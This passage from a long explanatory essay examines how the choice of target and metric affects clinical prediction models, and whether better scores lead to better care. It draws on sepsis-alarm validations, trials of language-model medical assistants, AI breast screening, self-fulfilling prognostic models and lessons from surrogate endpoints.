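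Going by the formulas that Watson-Daniels and colleagues cite, the single-target figures are percentages of the patients selected, while the 5% is a percentage of all patients. If there were 100 places for 1,000 patients, a single-target figure of 2% would be 2 people and the 5% would be 50. The choice of target may therefore matter even more than the published comparison suggests. A fair comparison would also have to count the patients whom a different single-target model could add to the list.

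When the programme took the top 10% of patients, more than half of those selected stayed on the list under every weighting. The proportion was lower for smaller programmes, so the choice of target matters most when places are scarcest.

The researchers also searched for the weights that would put the most Black patients in the top 3%, and found 5% for total costs, 0% for avoidable costs and 95% for chronic illnesses. Across the models they compared, the selected group's share of each outcome varied by less than 5 percentage points, but the share of Black patients in the group varied by more than 10. A hospital could therefore choose among defensible targets partly based on fairness while giving up little on its other aims.

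The percentages may not carry over to real hospitals. The researchers used linear models and synthetic data, and they calculated the ambiguity figures from only some of the patients and inputs to keep the computation manageable. How they put the predictions on a common scale also affects the results.

A more basic limit is that all three targets can be wrong in the same direction, just as ten models can. Suppose that, for a patient who rarely sees a doctor, total costs understate need by 8 points, avoidable costs by 5 and diagnosed illnesses by 2. Comparing the targets would show that they differ by up to 6 points, but not that they are all too low. If they all understated need by 5 points, they would agree perfectly. Patients who stay on the list under every weighting are safer choices than those who don't, but some of the sickest patients may never make the list.

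### A probability for each metric, or a range?

Someone who is unsure which metric is right could give each one a probability and choose the model with the best expected result. For the two alarms compared earlier, suppose clinicians are unsure whether a bedside visit becomes worthwhile at a risk of 2% or 10%. Per 10,000 patients, alarm B finds 100 more cases than A but raises 1,425 more false alarms. This makes A better by the equivalent of 58 cases if the threshold is 10%, and B better by the equivalent of 71 if it is 2%. The hospital should choose A if it thinks the 10% threshold is at least 55% likely to be right, since 71/(58 + 71) is about 0.55.

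The answer changes if the hospital counts in false alarms instead of cases. At a threshold of 10%, one case is worth 9 false alarms, so A is better by the equivalent of 525 false alarms. At 2%, one case is worth 49, so B is better by 3,475. The hospital should then choose A only if it is at least 87% sure of the 10% threshold. Counting in cases makes sense if clinicians agree on the value of finding a case but disagree about the harm of a false alarm. Counting in false alarms makes sense if it is the other way round. If they disagree about both, the hospital can't tell from its records which unit to use. If it were 70% sure of the 10% threshold, it would choose A when counting in cases and B when counting in false alarms.

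Less precise probabilities do not remove this difficulty. Jiménez and colleagues discuss credal sets, which represent doubt with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. If clinicians put the probability of the 10% threshold between 60% and 80%, A wins at every probability in that range when results are measured in one unit, but B does in the other.

Probabilities work better when the doubt is about a fact. A trial could show whether predicted illness or predicted cost better identifies the patients who would benefit from extra care. Until then, a hospital can reasonably assign a probability to each answer and update it as evidence arrives. Stutz and colleagues' method shows how expert opinions could supply the starting probabilities, though experts can share a mistake too. A trial could not settle how much a hospital should value saving money against improving health,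 and calling one answer "70% likely" hides the fact that someone has to decide.

The alternative is a multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every combination of data processing, definitions, exclusions and models that they consider admissible, and can summarise the results by their range. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) sets out the method formally. All the analyses must estimate the same quantity, or at least comparable ones. A cost in dollars and a number of illnesses aren't comparable, but the decisions based on them about whether a patient gets a place are, which is why multi-target multiplicity can compare the two targets.

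Using a range doesn't require probabilities, but someone must still decide what range is reasonable. Adding a fourth target can increase the number of ambiguous patients but not reduce it, while removing total cost because of its known bias can reduce the number but not increase it. If the models' ranking changes within the range, the range doesn't determine which one to use. A range is still the better starting point when people disagree about values, because it shows which patients the decision affects before anyone has to make it. If the same model ranks first throughout the range, the hospital can choose that model without resolving the disagreement.

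Recent research has begun to vary more than the random seed. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) defines a set of good models as those that perform similarly on every one of several metrics. Researchers can then compare these models on a further measure. This helps a hospital that cares about both AUROC and net benefit, but similar scores on both do not show that either metric is right. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) name the choice of objective as one reason why equally accurate models conflict. They recommend that companies retrain their models and tell users which people receive conflicting predictions. Retraining works with any kind of model, but it cannot reveal a fault in the target if every version has the same one.

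None of these studies varies metrics, targets and models in a single experiment. A hospital could do so by training models for three targets on 20 resampled datasets with ten seeds each, 600 models in all, and then using several metrics to choose among them. It should keep the results for each target separate. If 95% of the models trained to predict cost would select a patient but only 5% of those trained to predict illness would, pooling equal numbers of both gives a selection rate of 50%. That looks like random variation between models, even though nearly all of the conflict comes from the choice of target.

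## Do better scores lead to better care?

A prediction benefits a patient only if someone acts differently because of it. This is true even when a hospital's alarm predicts the right event, scores well on a metric its clinicians chose, and gives the same answer whenever the developers retrain it. Vollmer, Mateen and colleagues (2018) warned in *Machine learning and AI research for Patient Benefit* that predicting an event does not by itself help a clinician act differently. They knew of few medical algorithms, if any, that had conclusively improved patients' outcomes. Several large studies have since examined what happens after the prediction.

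### From an alarm to a life saved

A correct alarm improves a patient's care only if it arrives while treatment can still help and leads someone to do something effective that they would not have done anyway. Alarms also must not take up so much time that other patients get worse care.

This invented example starts with 100 patients who would die under a hospital's usual care. Each share applies to the patients left from the row above.

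| Step | Share | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm goes off | 80% | 80 |
| It comes early enough | 60% | 48 |
| Staff act on it, and would not have acted otherwise | 50% | 24 |
| The treatment prevents the death | 20% | 4.8 |

An alarm with a sensitivity of 80% therefore saves about 5 of the 100. Raising its sensitivity to 90% would save 5.4, while getting staff to act on 75% of timely alarms instead of 50% would save 7.2. A more sensitive alarm can also save fewer people. If the hospital reaches 90% by lowering the threshold, and the extra false alarms lead staff to act on only 40% of timely alarms, the alarm saves 4.3. If the extra calls also delay another patient's care and that patient dies, the net number saved falls to 3.3.

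Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, work out what old records can show about this. If the records date from before the alarm, then

outcomes prevented = true positives × (1 − ρ)

where ρ is a patient's risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it. With a perfect treatment, ρ is zero, so the number of true positives is the most that an alarm could prevent. If ρ is the same for everyone, the alarm with more true positives also prevents more outcomes, even if nobody knows what ρ is. But suppose two alarms each find 100 of 200 cases, and one finds the patients who are already too ill to save. Their sensitivities are equal, and only one of them is any use.

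Timing can have the same effect. Schuler and colleagues simulated patients as points that random gusts push along a line. Crossing a boundary represents the bad outcome. Treatment pushes the point back, but fails if the point is already moving too fast. They counted true positives in simulated records, then ran a simulated trial with 1,000 patients for each of four alarm thresholds.

| Risk threshold | True positives in the records | Share of alarms that were correct | Outcomes prevented in the trial |
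|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 702 | 77% | 606 |
| 40% | 348 | 80% | 74 |
| 60% | 98 | 72% | 0 |
| 80% | 13 | 62% | 27 |

Raising the threshold from 20% to 40% slightly increased the share of correct alarms, but most of those alarms came too late. The 27 prevented outcomes in the last row exceed the supposed maximum of 13 because each arm of the trial had different simulated patients. Differences of a few dozen can therefore be due to chance. The paper also lists 500 patients in the records, which doesn't fit its count of 908 first alarms at the lowest threshold. The trial produced 907 alarms at that threshold, so the columns are probably comparable.

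An alarm that comes in time may still tell doctors only what they already know. Ehrmann, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Making machine learning matter to clinicians*, define a model's actionability as its ability to improve medical decisions compared with clinicians' judgement alone. They propose measuring it early in development by how much the model reduces uncertainty:

actionability = entropy of the clinician's probabilities − entropy of the model's probabilities

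If a doctor considers four causes of a fever equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If a model then gives one cause a probability of 85% and the others 5% each, the entropy falls to 0.85 bits, so the model's actionability is 1.15 bits.

Ehrmann and colleagues recommend this measure only as a first filter before net benefit, and they acknowledge its faults. A model that always assigns 100% probability to one diagnosis gets the best possible score, even if it is always wrong. A sharper diagnosis may not change the treatment. A good screening tool may rightly increase doubt by pointing to a disease nobody had considered. A more direct test would be to ask doctors for their plan before and after they see the prediction, and count how often the plan changes for the better.

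### Two versions of a sepsis alarm

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes health-record software, released a sepsis alarm that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the alarm on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63, far below the company's own figure. The alarm missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study, and part of the disagreement was about the target variable. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise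 and not what matters to patients.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and by August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had adopted it. The new version's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients.

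The later steps look less impressive. Correct alarms typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first showed that they suspected sepsis, for example by ordering antibiotics. That may be enough time to help. But without a blood count, the alarm gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour, so the study excluded people who already had sepsis by then, who made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the health system. At the study's threshold, the alarm caught 60% of the remaining cases, which at the University of Michigan amounts to only 42% of all cases. Of the patients it flagged, 13% to 26% developed sepsis. If every score is counted separately, staff would have to respond to 24 to 69 alerts to find one case that began within the next four hours.

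*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's measured performance can depend on the way researchers score its predictions. The study covered 31,951 hospital stays during which the second version ran silently. The researchers first used one score per stay: the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. But clinicians can't pick out those eight hours, because they don't know in advance when sepsis will begin. When the researchers instead checked every hour whether sepsis followed within the next eight, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

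Hospitals often mute an alarm for a while after it goes off, to spare staff from repeated alarms. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, close to chance, probably because early false alarms silenced later alarms that mattered.

These results are worse than those from the four health systems, where individual scores had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 for outcomes in the next 4 or 12 hours. The four systems had adapted the model to their own patients, while Tuttle and colleagues used the standard version. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate AUROC for each hour and averaged the results. That average excludes any accuracy the model gains by assigning higher risk to the first hours in hospital, which nurses already know are the most dangerous.

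Neither 2026 study measured whether the alarm saved lives. The second version is a large improvement on the first, but only for the first step in the table.

### Correct answers that did not help

Language models offer a clear example of losses after the first step. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

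On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

The transcripts show two problems. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message was incomplete. People then often failed to pick out the correct suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39% were correct, only slightly more.

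Ordinary tests would not have revealed this. For some scenarios, a model answered more than 80% of related exam questions correctly, while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than the participants, and their results only weakly predicted how the participants did.

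The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more carefully. The three models are also old, and a newer one might generate better questions, but a developer would have to test it with people to find out.

Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a study the company published in *Science* in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. This is a harder test than an exam because the system has to decide what to find out. The study measured whether the final diagnosis was correct, but not what real patients would have told the system or whether the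 diagnosis would have changed their treatment and its result. The system could lose some accuracy with real patients and still keep part of its 47-point lead on the very hard cases, but a loss of about 60 points, like that of Bean's participants, would erase it.

Professionals can lose much of the benefit too. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinical officers with three years of training see most patients. The trial randomly gave 52 of 103 officers a language model that commented on their notes and plans during the visit. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and found that, with the model, the odds that an officer recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times as high.

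Patients did not clearly do better with the model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the 95% interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the direction of the difference, probably because the two groups' patients were distributed very differently across the clinics. A modest benefit from the model is possible, but a large one is unlikely.

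One reason may be that officers often didn't take the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model gave its most serious kind of warning, and rated 92% of its advice safe and appropriate. The officers followed it fully in 20% of cases and partly in 57%, and the experts thought only 28% of the officers' decisions were justified. Also, most patients with a minor illness recover whatever the clinic does, so better advice can't improve their outcomes much.

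### Finding more cancers

The strongest evidence that a good score can lead to better care comes from breast screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, a system marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest score, and one radiologist read each of the others. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the number of readings by 44%.

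Finding more cancers does not necessarily help women, because some tumours grow too slowly ever to cause harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are found between a clear mammogram and the next screening and are often aggressive. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a reduction of 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. This was enough to rule out an increase of 20% or more, which was the trial's aim.

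The counts show why the second measure was needed. In two groups of almost the same size, screening with AI found 76 more cancers (338 against 262), but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). If all the extra cancers would otherwise have appeared before the next screening, interval cancers would have fallen by about 76. Most of the extra cancers would probably have appeared later or never, although chance may have made the fall in interval cancers look smaller than it really is.

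This difference isn't visible in the sensitivity figures. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, counting interval cancers as the ones that screening missed. If the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity with AI would still have been 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the gain doesn't depend on preventing interval cancers. It will take much longer to find out whether fewer women die of breast cancer. Meanwhile, a clinic short of radiologists has good reason to use the system, since it cuts the number of readings by almost half without a large increase in interval cancers.

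### Predictions that make themselves come true

A model can also do harm while its score improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a cancer centre that offers radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. The treatment has side effects, so the centre reserves it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds an accurate model, which predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds the treatment from the patients it would have helped.

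Some invented numbers show what happens to the score.

| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Alive after six months if everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 40 |
| Alive after six months if the centre follows the model | 60 | 20 |

Following the model leads to 20 more deaths. Yet its AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' outcomes now differ more. The patients who did badly are the ones the model predicted would do badly, so their deaths appear to confirm that treating them would have been pointless. A model of the counterfactual target would have supported the opposite policy.

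A model's score can also fall when care improves. Suppose a model labels 100 patients high-risk and 100 low-risk, and without treatment 30 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients would have a heart attack. A clinic treats the high-risk group, and heart attacks in that group fall from 30 to 12. The two groups now have almost equal rates, so the model's AUROC drops from 0.66 to 0.53, and a hospital that judged the model by its AUROC would withdraw it.

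For simple cases like these, van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUROC means.

| Whom the hospital treats under the model | Whom it treated before | A rise in AUROC means | A fall means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good chance of a good outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
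| Patients with a good chance of a good outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

By contrast, Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has made no difference to patients. Either their treatment stayed the same, or it changed only where treatment has no effect. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 20% do, so a calibration check would reveal the problem. The usual response is to retrain the model on recent records. The new version would predict 20%, fit the data perfectly and make the harmful policy look better justified than before.

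These proofs assume two groups of patients and a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one. Most hospitals treat some patients and not others, and many other things can change an AUROC, so the table can't replace measuring outcomes. The paper also doesn't show how often such harm occurs. In its simulations, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUROC by more than 0.1, even when the treatment was good on average and worked similarly in both groups. Doctors do use predictions this way. For example, prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment.

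The sepsis alarm could make its own predictions look correct in another way. In the study of the four health systems, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the records will show a case of sepsis that the alarm predicted. The researchers acknowledge this may have inflated the alarm's measured accuracy. They found about as many sepsis cases as in earlier years, which suggests the effect was small, but the old version was sending alerts in those years too, so the earlier counts may also have been inflated.

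### What medicine learned from surrogate endpoints

Drug researchers have long faced a similar choice between a quick measure and the outcome that matters. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as cholesterol or tumour growth, that researchers use in place of an outcome such as survival to get a result sooner or from fewer patients. US regulators approved the drug bevacizumab for breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth, then withdrew that approval after further trials failed to show that women who took it lived longer.

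The best-known failure involved drugs that suppress extra heartbeats. People who have many of these beats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed the drugs in the belief that they saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this belief under conditions favourable to the drugs. It took only patients in whom a drug had already suppressed the extra beats, then randomly gave them that drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

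The extra heartbeats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them. But the drugs could also trigger dangerous heart rhythms, and this harm outweighed the benefit of suppressing the extra beats.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate must do to be trustworthy. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The central condition is that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect:

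P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Once doctors know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing the patient's treatment should not help them predict the outcome. The heart drugs failed this condition because they killed people in a way that the count of extra beats did not capture. Correlation between the surrogate and the outcome is much weaker evidence, and it was all that doctors had before CAST.

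For a prediction model, the "treatment" is the hospital's choice of alarm, the surrogate is the alarm's score and the outcome is death. Prentice's condition requires two alarms with the same score to lead to the same number of deaths. This can fail if one alarm gives its correct warnings too late, as the simulated patients show.

Prentice's condition doesn't transfer exactly, because it needs a value for each patient, such as a cholesterol level, and an AUROC is calculated for a whole group. A second method from drug research, which fits better, is to collect many randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the true outcome, and check whether treatments that improved the surrogate more also improved the outcome more. For alarms, this would take perhaps 20 trials, each comparing two alarms. If larger gains in net benefit reliably went with larger reductions in deaths, hospitals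 could judge the next alarm by its net benefit.

Even then, the result would apply only to hospitals that respond to alarms similarly. In the example with 100 patients, staff act on 50% of timely alarms, and raising sensitivity by 10 percentage points saves 0.6 lives. If staff acted on only 10% of timely alarms, the same improvement would save 0.12 lives.

### When is a trial worth the wait?

Such a collection of trials is a long way off. Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, cite a count in which only 22 of 521 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration had gone through a randomised trial. Schuler and colleagues say developers rely on old records instead partly because of the cost and time that trials require.

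Measuring an effect on deaths can require a very large trial. Suppose 2% of hospital patients die and an alarm prevents 4.8% of those deaths, as in the example. The death rate falls from 2.00% to 1.90%. A trial that randomises individual patients needs about 650,000 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting this. Randomising whole hospitals takes even more, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. With 10,000 patients per hospital and a correlation between their outcomes of only 0.001, the number grows 11-fold, to about 7 million. The Kenyan researchers decided not to extend their trial because detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

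No single hospital can run a trial of that size. But if 731 hospitals with 10,000 patients a year each used this alarm, it would save about 7,000 lives a year. An equally harmful alarm would cause as many deaths, and nobody would notice a change of one death per 1,000 patients without a comparison group. As more hospitals use a model, the case for a trial gets stronger and enough patients become easier to find.

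A trial also doesn't have to delay the model's introduction. Hospitals rarely switch on a new system everywhere at once, so they could choose at random which wards get it first and compare outcomes until the rest follow. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising which caregivers get access to the model. They prefer this to comparing outcomes before and after the model is introduced, because other things change over time too.

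Smaller studies can check one step at a time. A trial that randomises patients needs fewer than 800 people with sepsis to find out whether an alarm raises the share who get timely antibiotics from 50% to 60%. A positive result doesn't prove that the alarm saves lives, as the better treatment plans in Kenya show. A clearly negative result is more decisive, because an alarm that doesn't change patients' care can't help them, and the hospital learns this without paying for a larger trial.

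Whether a better score is enough evidence for using a model depends on what the model will change. If a hospital is replacing one sepsis alarm with another, and staff will respond in the same way and about as early, it can reasonably choose the one with the better score. A first alarm needs more evidence because it creates new work and nobody knows how staff will respond. The case for a trial is strongest when a model will be used to decide who goes without treatment, because harm to those patients may make the model's score look better.
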